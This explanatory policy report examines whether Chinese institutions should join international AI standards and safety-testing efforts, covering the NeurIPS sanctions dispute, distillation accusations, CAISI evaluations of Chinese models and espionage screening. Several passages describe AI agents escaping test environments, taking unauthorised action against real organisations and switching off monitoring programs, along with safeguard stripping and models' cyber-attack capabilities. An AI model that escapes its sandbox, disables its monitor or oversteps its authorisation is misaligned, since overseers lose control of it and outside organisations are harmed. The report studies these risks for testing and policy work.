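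Industry groups can choose their own members, and at least one has given TikTok a senior role. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for attaching to an image or video a record of where it came from and whether AI made it. TikTok joined in 2024, the year NIST removed the ByteDance employee from its consortium's chat group. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* called TikTok the first major social media platform to support the standard. On 28 July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

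C2PA has a practical reason to want TikTok as a member, because a label showing that a video is AI-generated does little good if the platform where people watch the video removes or ignores it. The standard is public, so members learn few secrets by joining. But a seat on the steering committee brings influence over the coalition's direction, and it is not obvious whether TikTok's seat belongs to the worldwide business that ByteDance still owns or to the American joint venture. The TikTok official whom C2PA quotes works on global public policy, which suggests the worldwide business.

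### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, had much the same experience as IEEE in 2026. In a handbook published on 23 March, the California-based foundation that runs the conference said that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it could not accept their papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reproduces the clause.

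The NeurIPS handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covers several lists with different legal effects. Americans may not do business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury often uses against drug traffickers and militants. Another list covers companies that the Treasury connects with China's military, including Huawei, and only bars Americans from trading in their securities. It does not stop anyone from reviewing a Huawei engineer's paper. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS seemed to ban both groups.

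Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference. The association accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

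On 27 March NeurIPS returned to its earlier rule of refusing papers only from those on the SDN list, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. That may well be true, but the threatened boycott gave it a strong reason to correct the mistake quickly. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, and NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review submissions.

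The legal position is less settled for NeurIPS than it was for IEEE in 2019. IEEE faced the Commerce Department's export rules, and officials confirmed that these did not cover its publishing. NeurIPS has to follow Treasury sanctions, which restrict services as well as exports. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In a 2024 settlement it accepted that a sanctioned person may speak at a public conference under narrow conditions. Both decisions favour openness, but neither settles whether a conference may review a paper from a listed institution.

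NeurIPS has not made its rule much clearer. In a later version of its handbook, the section on institutional eligibility is a single line referring authors to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list. An author at a Chinese university might still not know which rule applies.

The dispute continued after the apology, even though the ban had lasted only four days. In April, The Wire China reported that the Chinese association would still not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear of harming their careers at home. Chinese scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. BIS had worried about the same reaction in standards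 work, where members who feel unwelcome may build their own institutions.

Some Chinese institutions are still involved. The organising committee for the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, includes a researcher from Peking University. Another member, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, co-chairs the track on evaluations and datasets, where researchers present new ways to test AI systems.

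## Should Chinese institutions take part in international safety testing?

Chinese researchers help run AI conferences, and China votes on international AI standards. China also produces the strongest AI models outside the United States, but no Chinese institution belongs to the network through which government institutes compare their safety tests.

### China's place since 2023

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several Conservative politicians objected, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. Sunak believed a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include every leading AI power. China attended and signed a declaration that many AI risks "are inherently international in nature". The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed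 to work with companies on testing models before release.

The same division has mostly lasted, with China taking part when governments describe the risks of AI but not when they test models together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that thirty countries, including China and the United States, worked on the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024. Experts write the report from existing research, so a Chinese contributor needs no access to anyone's model.

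Governments set up the testing network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UK AISI, its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) attributes the new name to a "re-focus" on long-term priorities.

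The founders designed the network for governments that had an AI safety institute or a similar office, and China had no single such body in 2024. A few months later, several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. It consists of existing bodies and is not a government testing laboratory. A foreign institute wanting to work with it would have to find out which member could test a model and whether that member could commit the Chinese government to anything.

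The network's tests have been fairly modest. In its first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download. They used existing tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explained that their experts met every week and recorded small choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and where to cut off long ones, to see how these affected the results. A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

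Little in either exercise would have been dangerous to show a Chinese scientist. The network has also published some of its conclusions, including the practices and open questions in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A laboratory in Beijing can adopt these practices without being a member, but it has no vote on them, and its experience with Chinese-language models may never reach the people who revise them.

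### Washington and Beijing start talking

The American and Chinese governments have had more contact with each other than China has had with the network. Their officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials discussed AI in their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry.

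President Xi made a state visit to the United States that same week, and by its end the two governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI", and promises the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. Neither text mentions testing models. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on communication in a military crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

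The incident channel will be of limited use until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes an American laboratory's test environment and tries and fails to break into a Chinese company. American officials might regard this as a failed experiment that nobody needs to report, while Chinese officials who found the traces might regard it as an attack. Agents in UK AISI's tests did take unauthorised action against real organisations in July 2026. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested a common definition of an AI incident as a good subject for cooperation more than a year before the channel existed.

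### What can rivals safely share?

Bucknall and colleagues try to answer this question subject by subject, because they think "AI safety" covers work of very different sensitivity. They consider four ways cooperation could backfire. It could advance the most powerful AI in general, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. It could help the rival more than the leader. It could reveal secrets about things other than AI, since two countries can't seriously study how an AI model might attack a power grid without discussing the weak points of a real one. And it could let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

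They then rate four areas of work against these risks.

| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
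| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

**Protocols** are written procedures and good practice, such as how a company should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They score best because they mostly record what all participants already know. Bucknall and colleagues accept that countries sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies, but consider this risk small.

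Verification means checking a claim about an AI system without learning much else about it. For example, an inspector might confirm that a company trained a model with no more than an agreed amount of computing power. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. Verification is riskier than writing protocols because an inspector may notice a data centre's security arrangements. A country that helps design a device used for verification could also build in a way to cheat. Developing the device in public, with rewards for people who find flaws, would make cheating harder.

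Shared infrastructure includes software and computers. Sharing a general testing program reveals little, and UK AISI already publishes its own. A jointly owned computing centre is riskier because a partner could use it to train a harmful model.

Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation on evaluations as riskier than cooperation on protocols and verification, mainly because of elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform at its best. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved models' answers on many tasks. Developers built it into their products after testers found it useful, and a rival who learned an unpublished technique of this kind could do the same. Tests on weapons and hacking also rely on expert knowledge that governments keep secret, and a joint test may require giving the partner access to the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues think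 a partner would be unlikely to misuse that access undetected, but offer no evidence.

All these ratings are the judgement of the paper's writers, not measurements. They deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation, so the table can't show whether a given project is worth its risk. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, but two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and has an obvious interest in cooperation. The paper appeared in April 2025, before American agencies published their most serious accusations against Chinese AI companies.

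Still, the analysis's claim that risks vary more within an area than between areas holds up well. Testing whether a model invents facts requires no secret information, while testing whether it can help make a nerve agent requires a great deal. A rule that admitted Chinese institutions to all evaluations, or excluded them from all, would therefore be wrong for one of these tests.

### One method, two laboratories

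American and Chinese laboratories can run a joint test without sharing models. For example, each could measure how often its own AI agents switch off a program that is monitoring them. The results matter to both countries, and the test requires no knowledge of weapons.

The two laboratories first write and publish a shared test. It specifies the task, which is a routine piece of programming on a simulated computer, and what counts as a failure. It also sets the conditions, including the agent's tools, its computing limit, the wording of its instructions and the number of attempts. Each laboratory then writes its own private variations on the task, so that neither can train a model on the exact questions the other will use.

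Before testing anything secret, both run the published version on the same downloadable model, as the network's members did with Llama. Say each makes 200 attempts. The American laboratory records 12 failures (6 per cent) and the Chinese one 15 (7.5 per cent). The standard error of the difference between two such rates, which shows roughly how far apart they would typically be by luck, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/200 + 1/200) )

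where *p* is the combined failure rate, here 6.75 per cent. That gives about 2.5 percentage points. The two results are only 1.5 points apart, so the laboratories have no reason to think they are running different tests. If the Chinese laboratory had recorded 40 failures, or 20 per cent, the gap would be about four standard errors. Something in the two set-ups would have to differ, and the teams would need to find it before going further.

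Each side now runs the test on its own unreleased models, on its own computers, and tells the other only the failure rate. Neither gets access to the other's weights, prompts or engineers. The American company reveals how its model behaves on one kind of task, information it might have published anyway.

The obvious weakness is that either laboratory could lie. As a partial remedy, each could publish a cryptographic hash of its model's weights before the test, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if the file changes. If the laboratory later publishes the weights, outsiders can confirm that they match the hash and repeat the test. This would work well for Chinese companies that release their weights but not for an American company that keeps them secret, so Chinese participants could fairly complain that only their own honesty was open to checking. Researchers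 are developing ways to prove mathematically that a particular model earned a particular score without revealing the model, and Bucknall and colleagues list these among the subjects that rivals could work on together.

The laboratories also have to decide how hard to try to draw out harmful behaviour from the models. If both use only simple, published instructions, neither gives away its best elicitation methods, but both may underestimate the problem. Simple instructions are probably good enough for testing whether a model behaves badly without being asked to, but they aren't good enough for testing the most damage it could do.

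### The case for keeping China out

Many American lawmakers want CAISI to study Chinese AI rather than treat China as a partner. In May 2025 the Republican chairman of the House committee on China and its senior Democrat wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following month. They wanted it to assess the abilities and weaknesses of the best Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for developments in the competition with China. *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) called the release of DeepSeek's R1 that January a "wake-up call". The lawmakers wanted the United States "to avoid strategic surprise".

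The accusations became more serious in April 2026, when the White House issued a memo blaming foreign groups, mainly in China, for "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the copies could appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

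On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies estimate that the six extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The six allegedly got round American companies' bans on Chinese customers by using resellers known as "transfer stations", cloud providers, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers.

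Distillation is not wrong in itself. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that large AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and that academics often distil other people's for research. The agencies also call it legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the sellers' terms.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, many months after R1. Later versions of V3 could explain part of the discrepancy, but then the stated period is wrong. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Because of the June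 export controls, customers had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have copied Fable 5 late in training, but the public version of the advisory does not show how the agencies know this. These problems do not make the general accusation unlikely, since OpenAI and Anthropic had separately reported similar campaigns.

In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee published a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese models. Its five findings are:

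- Chinese models with downloadable weights are already common in the American economy, and hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and performance, and the United States has no competitive alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers.
- Beijing deliberately uses free weights, state money and low prices to make other countries dependent.
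- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of the ways in which Chinese models behave differently.

The chairmen based much of this on documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb told them that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 customer-service exchanges a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere had built its main coding model on one of Moonshot's, a fact that became public only when an outside developer worked it out. The chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since a company may download the same model many times, or try it once and delete it.

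An American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Testers reduced the Chinese model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen conclude that the United States can no longer assume it is safely six months ahead in cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, but their point is stronger than that small difference suggests, because the Chinese model's weights are already public and nobody can restrict access to them as Anthropic could with its model.

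The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and bans on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and the report's headings indicate that the chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to work with allies.

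The documents deal mainly with theft and dependence, but they support a serious argument against joint testing. If Chinese companies have taken restricted material whenever they could, and their government probably knew, then an American institute should expect anything sensitive it shares with a Chinese university or laboratory to reach those companies. Membership in the network would also let Chinese developers present their models as internationally tested, which would help them win the customers the chairmen want to keep away from them. And the United States can download and test Chinese models without giving anything in return.

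The distillation evidence is less relevant to the argument than it looks. Any paying customer could use the routes the agencies describe, so excluding Chinese scientists from safety work would not have closed any of them. The evidence also shows that a Chinese developer with early access to an unreleased American model would have a strong motive to copy it. That is a good reason to refuse such access, but not to refuse to agree on a definition of an incident.

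The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which could harm honest testing. A Chinese safety researcher who sends thousands of test questions through a reseller, because Anthropic does not sell in China, would look much like a distiller. She might receive altered answers and publish wrong conclusions about the model's safety.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

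CAISI has done much of what the lawmakers asked for in 2025. It tests Chinese models in broadly the same way as American ones. It runs a set of tasks, combines the results into one scale and compares the model with others of known ability.

| Chinese model | Developer | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic |
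| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind the leading American models when tested in April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Released in June 2026; overall about equal to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and in cyber to Opus 4.6 of February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks in July 2026, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the result for GLM-5.2. NIST also counted downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, the model had only a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point, which shows that a strong Chinese model doesn't automatically attract users.

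CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 jointly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. One of their two tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

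The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used on American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

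CAISI's combined scale works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance. Kimi K3's position on the scale is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the institutes had tested the other models on more tasks.

The institute ran only some of its cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. It did not explain further, but one likely problem is that testing a model on a rival's server can also leak the tester's secrets, since the rival receives every test question. Once the weights are public, the institute can avoid this risk by running the model on its own machines.

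### What testing at a distance can't do

Testing a rival's model requires neither trust nor permission, and it has so far produced better public evidence about Chinese AI than any dialogue. But this testing can start only once the model is available to outsiders, which is too late to get problems fixed before release. When CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed hacking, the model was already on sale, and Moonshot was due to publish its weights within days, after which it could not recall them.

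The method also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. The House chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricts access, CAISI will know about as little of China's best systems as Chinese institutes know of the unreleased models in San Francisco. Each government would then have to guess how capable the other's models are, and a government that fears it is behind has a reason to cut its own safety testing short. The lawmakers who want to avoid strategic surprise should therefore see some value in even a limited exchange of test results.

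Chinese models can also harm people in countries that have restricted them. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The chairmen write that, according to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They rightly cite the case as a warning about Chinese AI, but a ban on Chinese models in American offices would not stop a criminal abroad from using one against an American bank. Only the developer can decide to test such a model properly before releasing it, or not to release it at all.

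A good objection is that persuading Chinese developers to write better safeguards will achieve little if someone can strip them from a model for $4,400. It would be more useful to discuss what level of hacking or biological skill in a model should stop a company from publishing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues class such thresholds as protocols, a category in which they rate every risk as minimal. These discussions could also build on the voluntary safety commitments, organised by a government think tank, that 17 Chinese companies have signed.

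Governments have several choices between full membership of the network and complete exclusion. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) proposes that the United States hold Chinese and American models to one testing standard, rather than ban Chinese models or ignore their risks. This would not require Chinese participation, but it would give Chinese developers a clear target and make it harder for them to dismiss a bad result as political. The network could also invite Chinese experts to discuss published methods as observers, without access to private questions or unreleased models. A shared test like the one on monitoring would involve closer cooperation, and either side could stop at any point without losing much.

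The United States can also share a safety technique without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, because an accident on either side could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues note that it could do this partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Many AI safety methods, such as a way to detect that an agent has disabled its monitor, could also be explained without revealing sensitive information, but a list of an American model's unfixed weaknesses could not be shared safely.

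American law would complicate some of these arrangements. Z.ai is on the Entity List, so an American who wanted to give it unpublished technology would often need a licence, and the Commerce Department's exemption for standards work would cover only some of that technology. A university that is not on the list is much easier to work with. Observers from Tsinghua could join a discussion of test methods without anyone releasing controlled technology to them, provided the discussion stayed on published material.

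## Does screening by nationality, employer or owner work, and what does it cost?

Most rules on who may take part are based on predictions about who might pass on a secret. Criminal trials provide firmer evidence, because prosecutors have to prove what a person took. The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google in California as a software engineer in 2019.

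### What the courts have found

Ding wrote software for the chips in the data centres where Google trains its AI models, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. He started copying them on 21 May 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he pasted the contents of Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Over the next year he uploaded more than 500 files, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

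About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, for roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding did not tell Google about the start-up or about the Chinese company he had himself founded by May 2023.

Google detected a new upload by Ding in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Three weeks later the company learned that he had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing in November. Its investigators searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

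A nationality rule would have kept out Ding and every other Chinese citizen at Google. He would probably have passed a background check, since his known business ties to China date from 2022, three years after Google hired him. The best evidence against him was in Google's network records, and some of it had been there for 19 months before anyone looked.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage charge requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. To show that link, prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he would help China match the international level in computing power. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic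 Espionage* adds that he intended to benefit two organisations controlled by the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", Chhabria wrote in the ruling (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He let the theft convictions stand, sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company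 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

For now, the leading AI espionage case is one of theft for private gain. Google still lost control of its secrets, and a company in China that obtained them might have had to share them with the state. But the case is weak evidence that a Chinese engineer in California is likely to be working for China's government.

Chhabria had also said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to who steals, because investigators who look hardest at suspects with Chinese ties will find most of their thieves among them, even if people without those ties commit most of the thefts.

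A citizenship check would miss a case like Chenguang Gong's. Gong, an engineer, had both American and Chinese citizenship, and export law would have treated him as an American. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. He received 46 months in prison for stealing technology that the government uses to detect missile launches, the US Department of Justice announced.

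A Chinese intelligence officer contacted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor originally from China, through social media and paid him about $13,000 over 18 months for information about ships and weapons. A judge sentenced Wei to sixteen and a half years in prison, Courthouse News reported. A check on his employers and sources of funding would probably not have revealed the officer's contact with him.

None of these three cases involved AI safety evaluation. The ByteDance employee whom NIST removed from its consortium's chat group in 2024 had been among people doing evaluation work, but NIST did not accuse her of spying. These facts are only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because the profession is small and new, and Ding's case shows how long a theft can go unnoticed even at a company with good records.

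### What suspicion costs

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying for China. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the department charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. Prosecutors also pursued scientists for failing to disclose ties rather than for stealing secrets. They accused the chemist Feng Tao of hiding his links to China, but the judge did not send him to prison and ruled that he had not harmed his university or funding agency, according to Chemistry World's *US chemist Feng Tao avoids prison sentence for hiding ties to China*.

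*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified themselves as Chinese, in which 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey measured perceptions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But a scientist who expects to be investigated has a good reason to avoid sensitive government work, whether or not the fear is justified.

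Sheehan and Zhuang also cite studies that recorded a sharp rise in Chinese-origin researchers leaving the United States for China, across many disciplines. Their own count suggests that established AI researchers mostly stayed. They started with 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 100 of whom had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. They found that 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

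Because the sample is only 100 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 79 to 92 per cent. In the past, around 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so there is no sign of a mass departure. But losing ten people can matter a great deal when one of them is Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Nobody has shown that American suspicion drove him home, and the chance to start a large company in China may have been reason enough.

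Younger researchers seem more likely to stay in China or return there. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) reports on a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 28 per cent had returned to China, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, 68 per cent had stayed in the country, up from about a third. These figures are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 per cent, which covers people who were already publishing in America in 2019, while the newer count also includes recent graduates.

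The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Screening is at most one cause. The Economist also mentions American funding cuts, uncertainty about visas, improving Chinese universities and a Chinese recruitment plan that offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000).

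Purdue University is a more direct example of what an institution can lose by screening. In 2025 it withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. The university gained some protection from criticism in Congress but lost students it had already judged good enough to admit.

The United States has a lot to lose from such screening. In the 2025 count, roughly 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, about as many as had an American one. The share was 27 per cent in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38 per cent for 2022, so it has risen since 2019 but perhaps not since 2022.

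Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds or tests the leading models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics have strong career reasons to publish at NeurIPS, while much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories. It found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and management staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

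A first degree also doesn't show someone's current citizenship. Many of the 35 per cent may now hold green cards or American passports, so a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude a smaller share, possibly much smaller. A rule that admits only US citizens, like the one for CAISI's research post, excludes more people. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

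### How many innocent people does a good test flag?

Even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people if very few of the people screened are guilty. In an invented example, 10,000 researchers apply for sensitive AI work, and ten of them would pass secrets to a foreign government. A screening test correctly flags 80 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

The test catches eight of the ten. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,990 applicants, or about 500 people. That is 62 innocent people for each guilty one, and a flagged applicant has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being guilty. In general, the number of innocent people flagged for each bad actor caught is

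*f*(1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

where *b* is the share of bad actors, *d* the share of them that the test detects, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags.

| Invented screening rule | Guilty people caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 500 | 62 |
| Detects 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 8 | 100 | 12 |
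| Detects 20% because spies have prepared, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 500 | 250 |
| Excludes all 3,000 Chinese citizens, 8 of them guilty | 8 | 2,992 | 374 |

The nationality rule does worst here, even though the example assumes that eight of the ten spies are Chinese citizens. It catches no more spies than the ordinary test and excludes six times as many innocent people.

The weakest assumption is that there are ten bad actors, because nobody knows the real number. If there were 100 among the 10,000, the ordinary test would catch 80 and wrongly flag 495 innocent people, or about six for each bad actor caught. People who disagree about screening often make different, unstated assumptions about how many bad actors there are.

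The test's effect also depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose each of them has a careful interview that identifies seven of the eight spies and wrongly fails 2 per cent of the innocent researchers. The organiser would turn away seven spies and ten innocent researchers. The other 490 innocent researchers would spend an afternoon being interviewed, which is unpleasant but much better than losing a career.

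If the organiser instead excludes everyone the test flags, it must believe that preventing one leak is worth wrongly excluding 62 people. That could be true if the leak would expose a list of unfixed weaknesses in a model that millions of people use, but it is hard to believe if the leak would expose a draft standard that will be public in six months.

NIST's old reviews of laboratory guests turned away almost nobody, so they can't have excluded many innocent people, though they may have missed some people who posed a risk.

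### Four researchers, four rules

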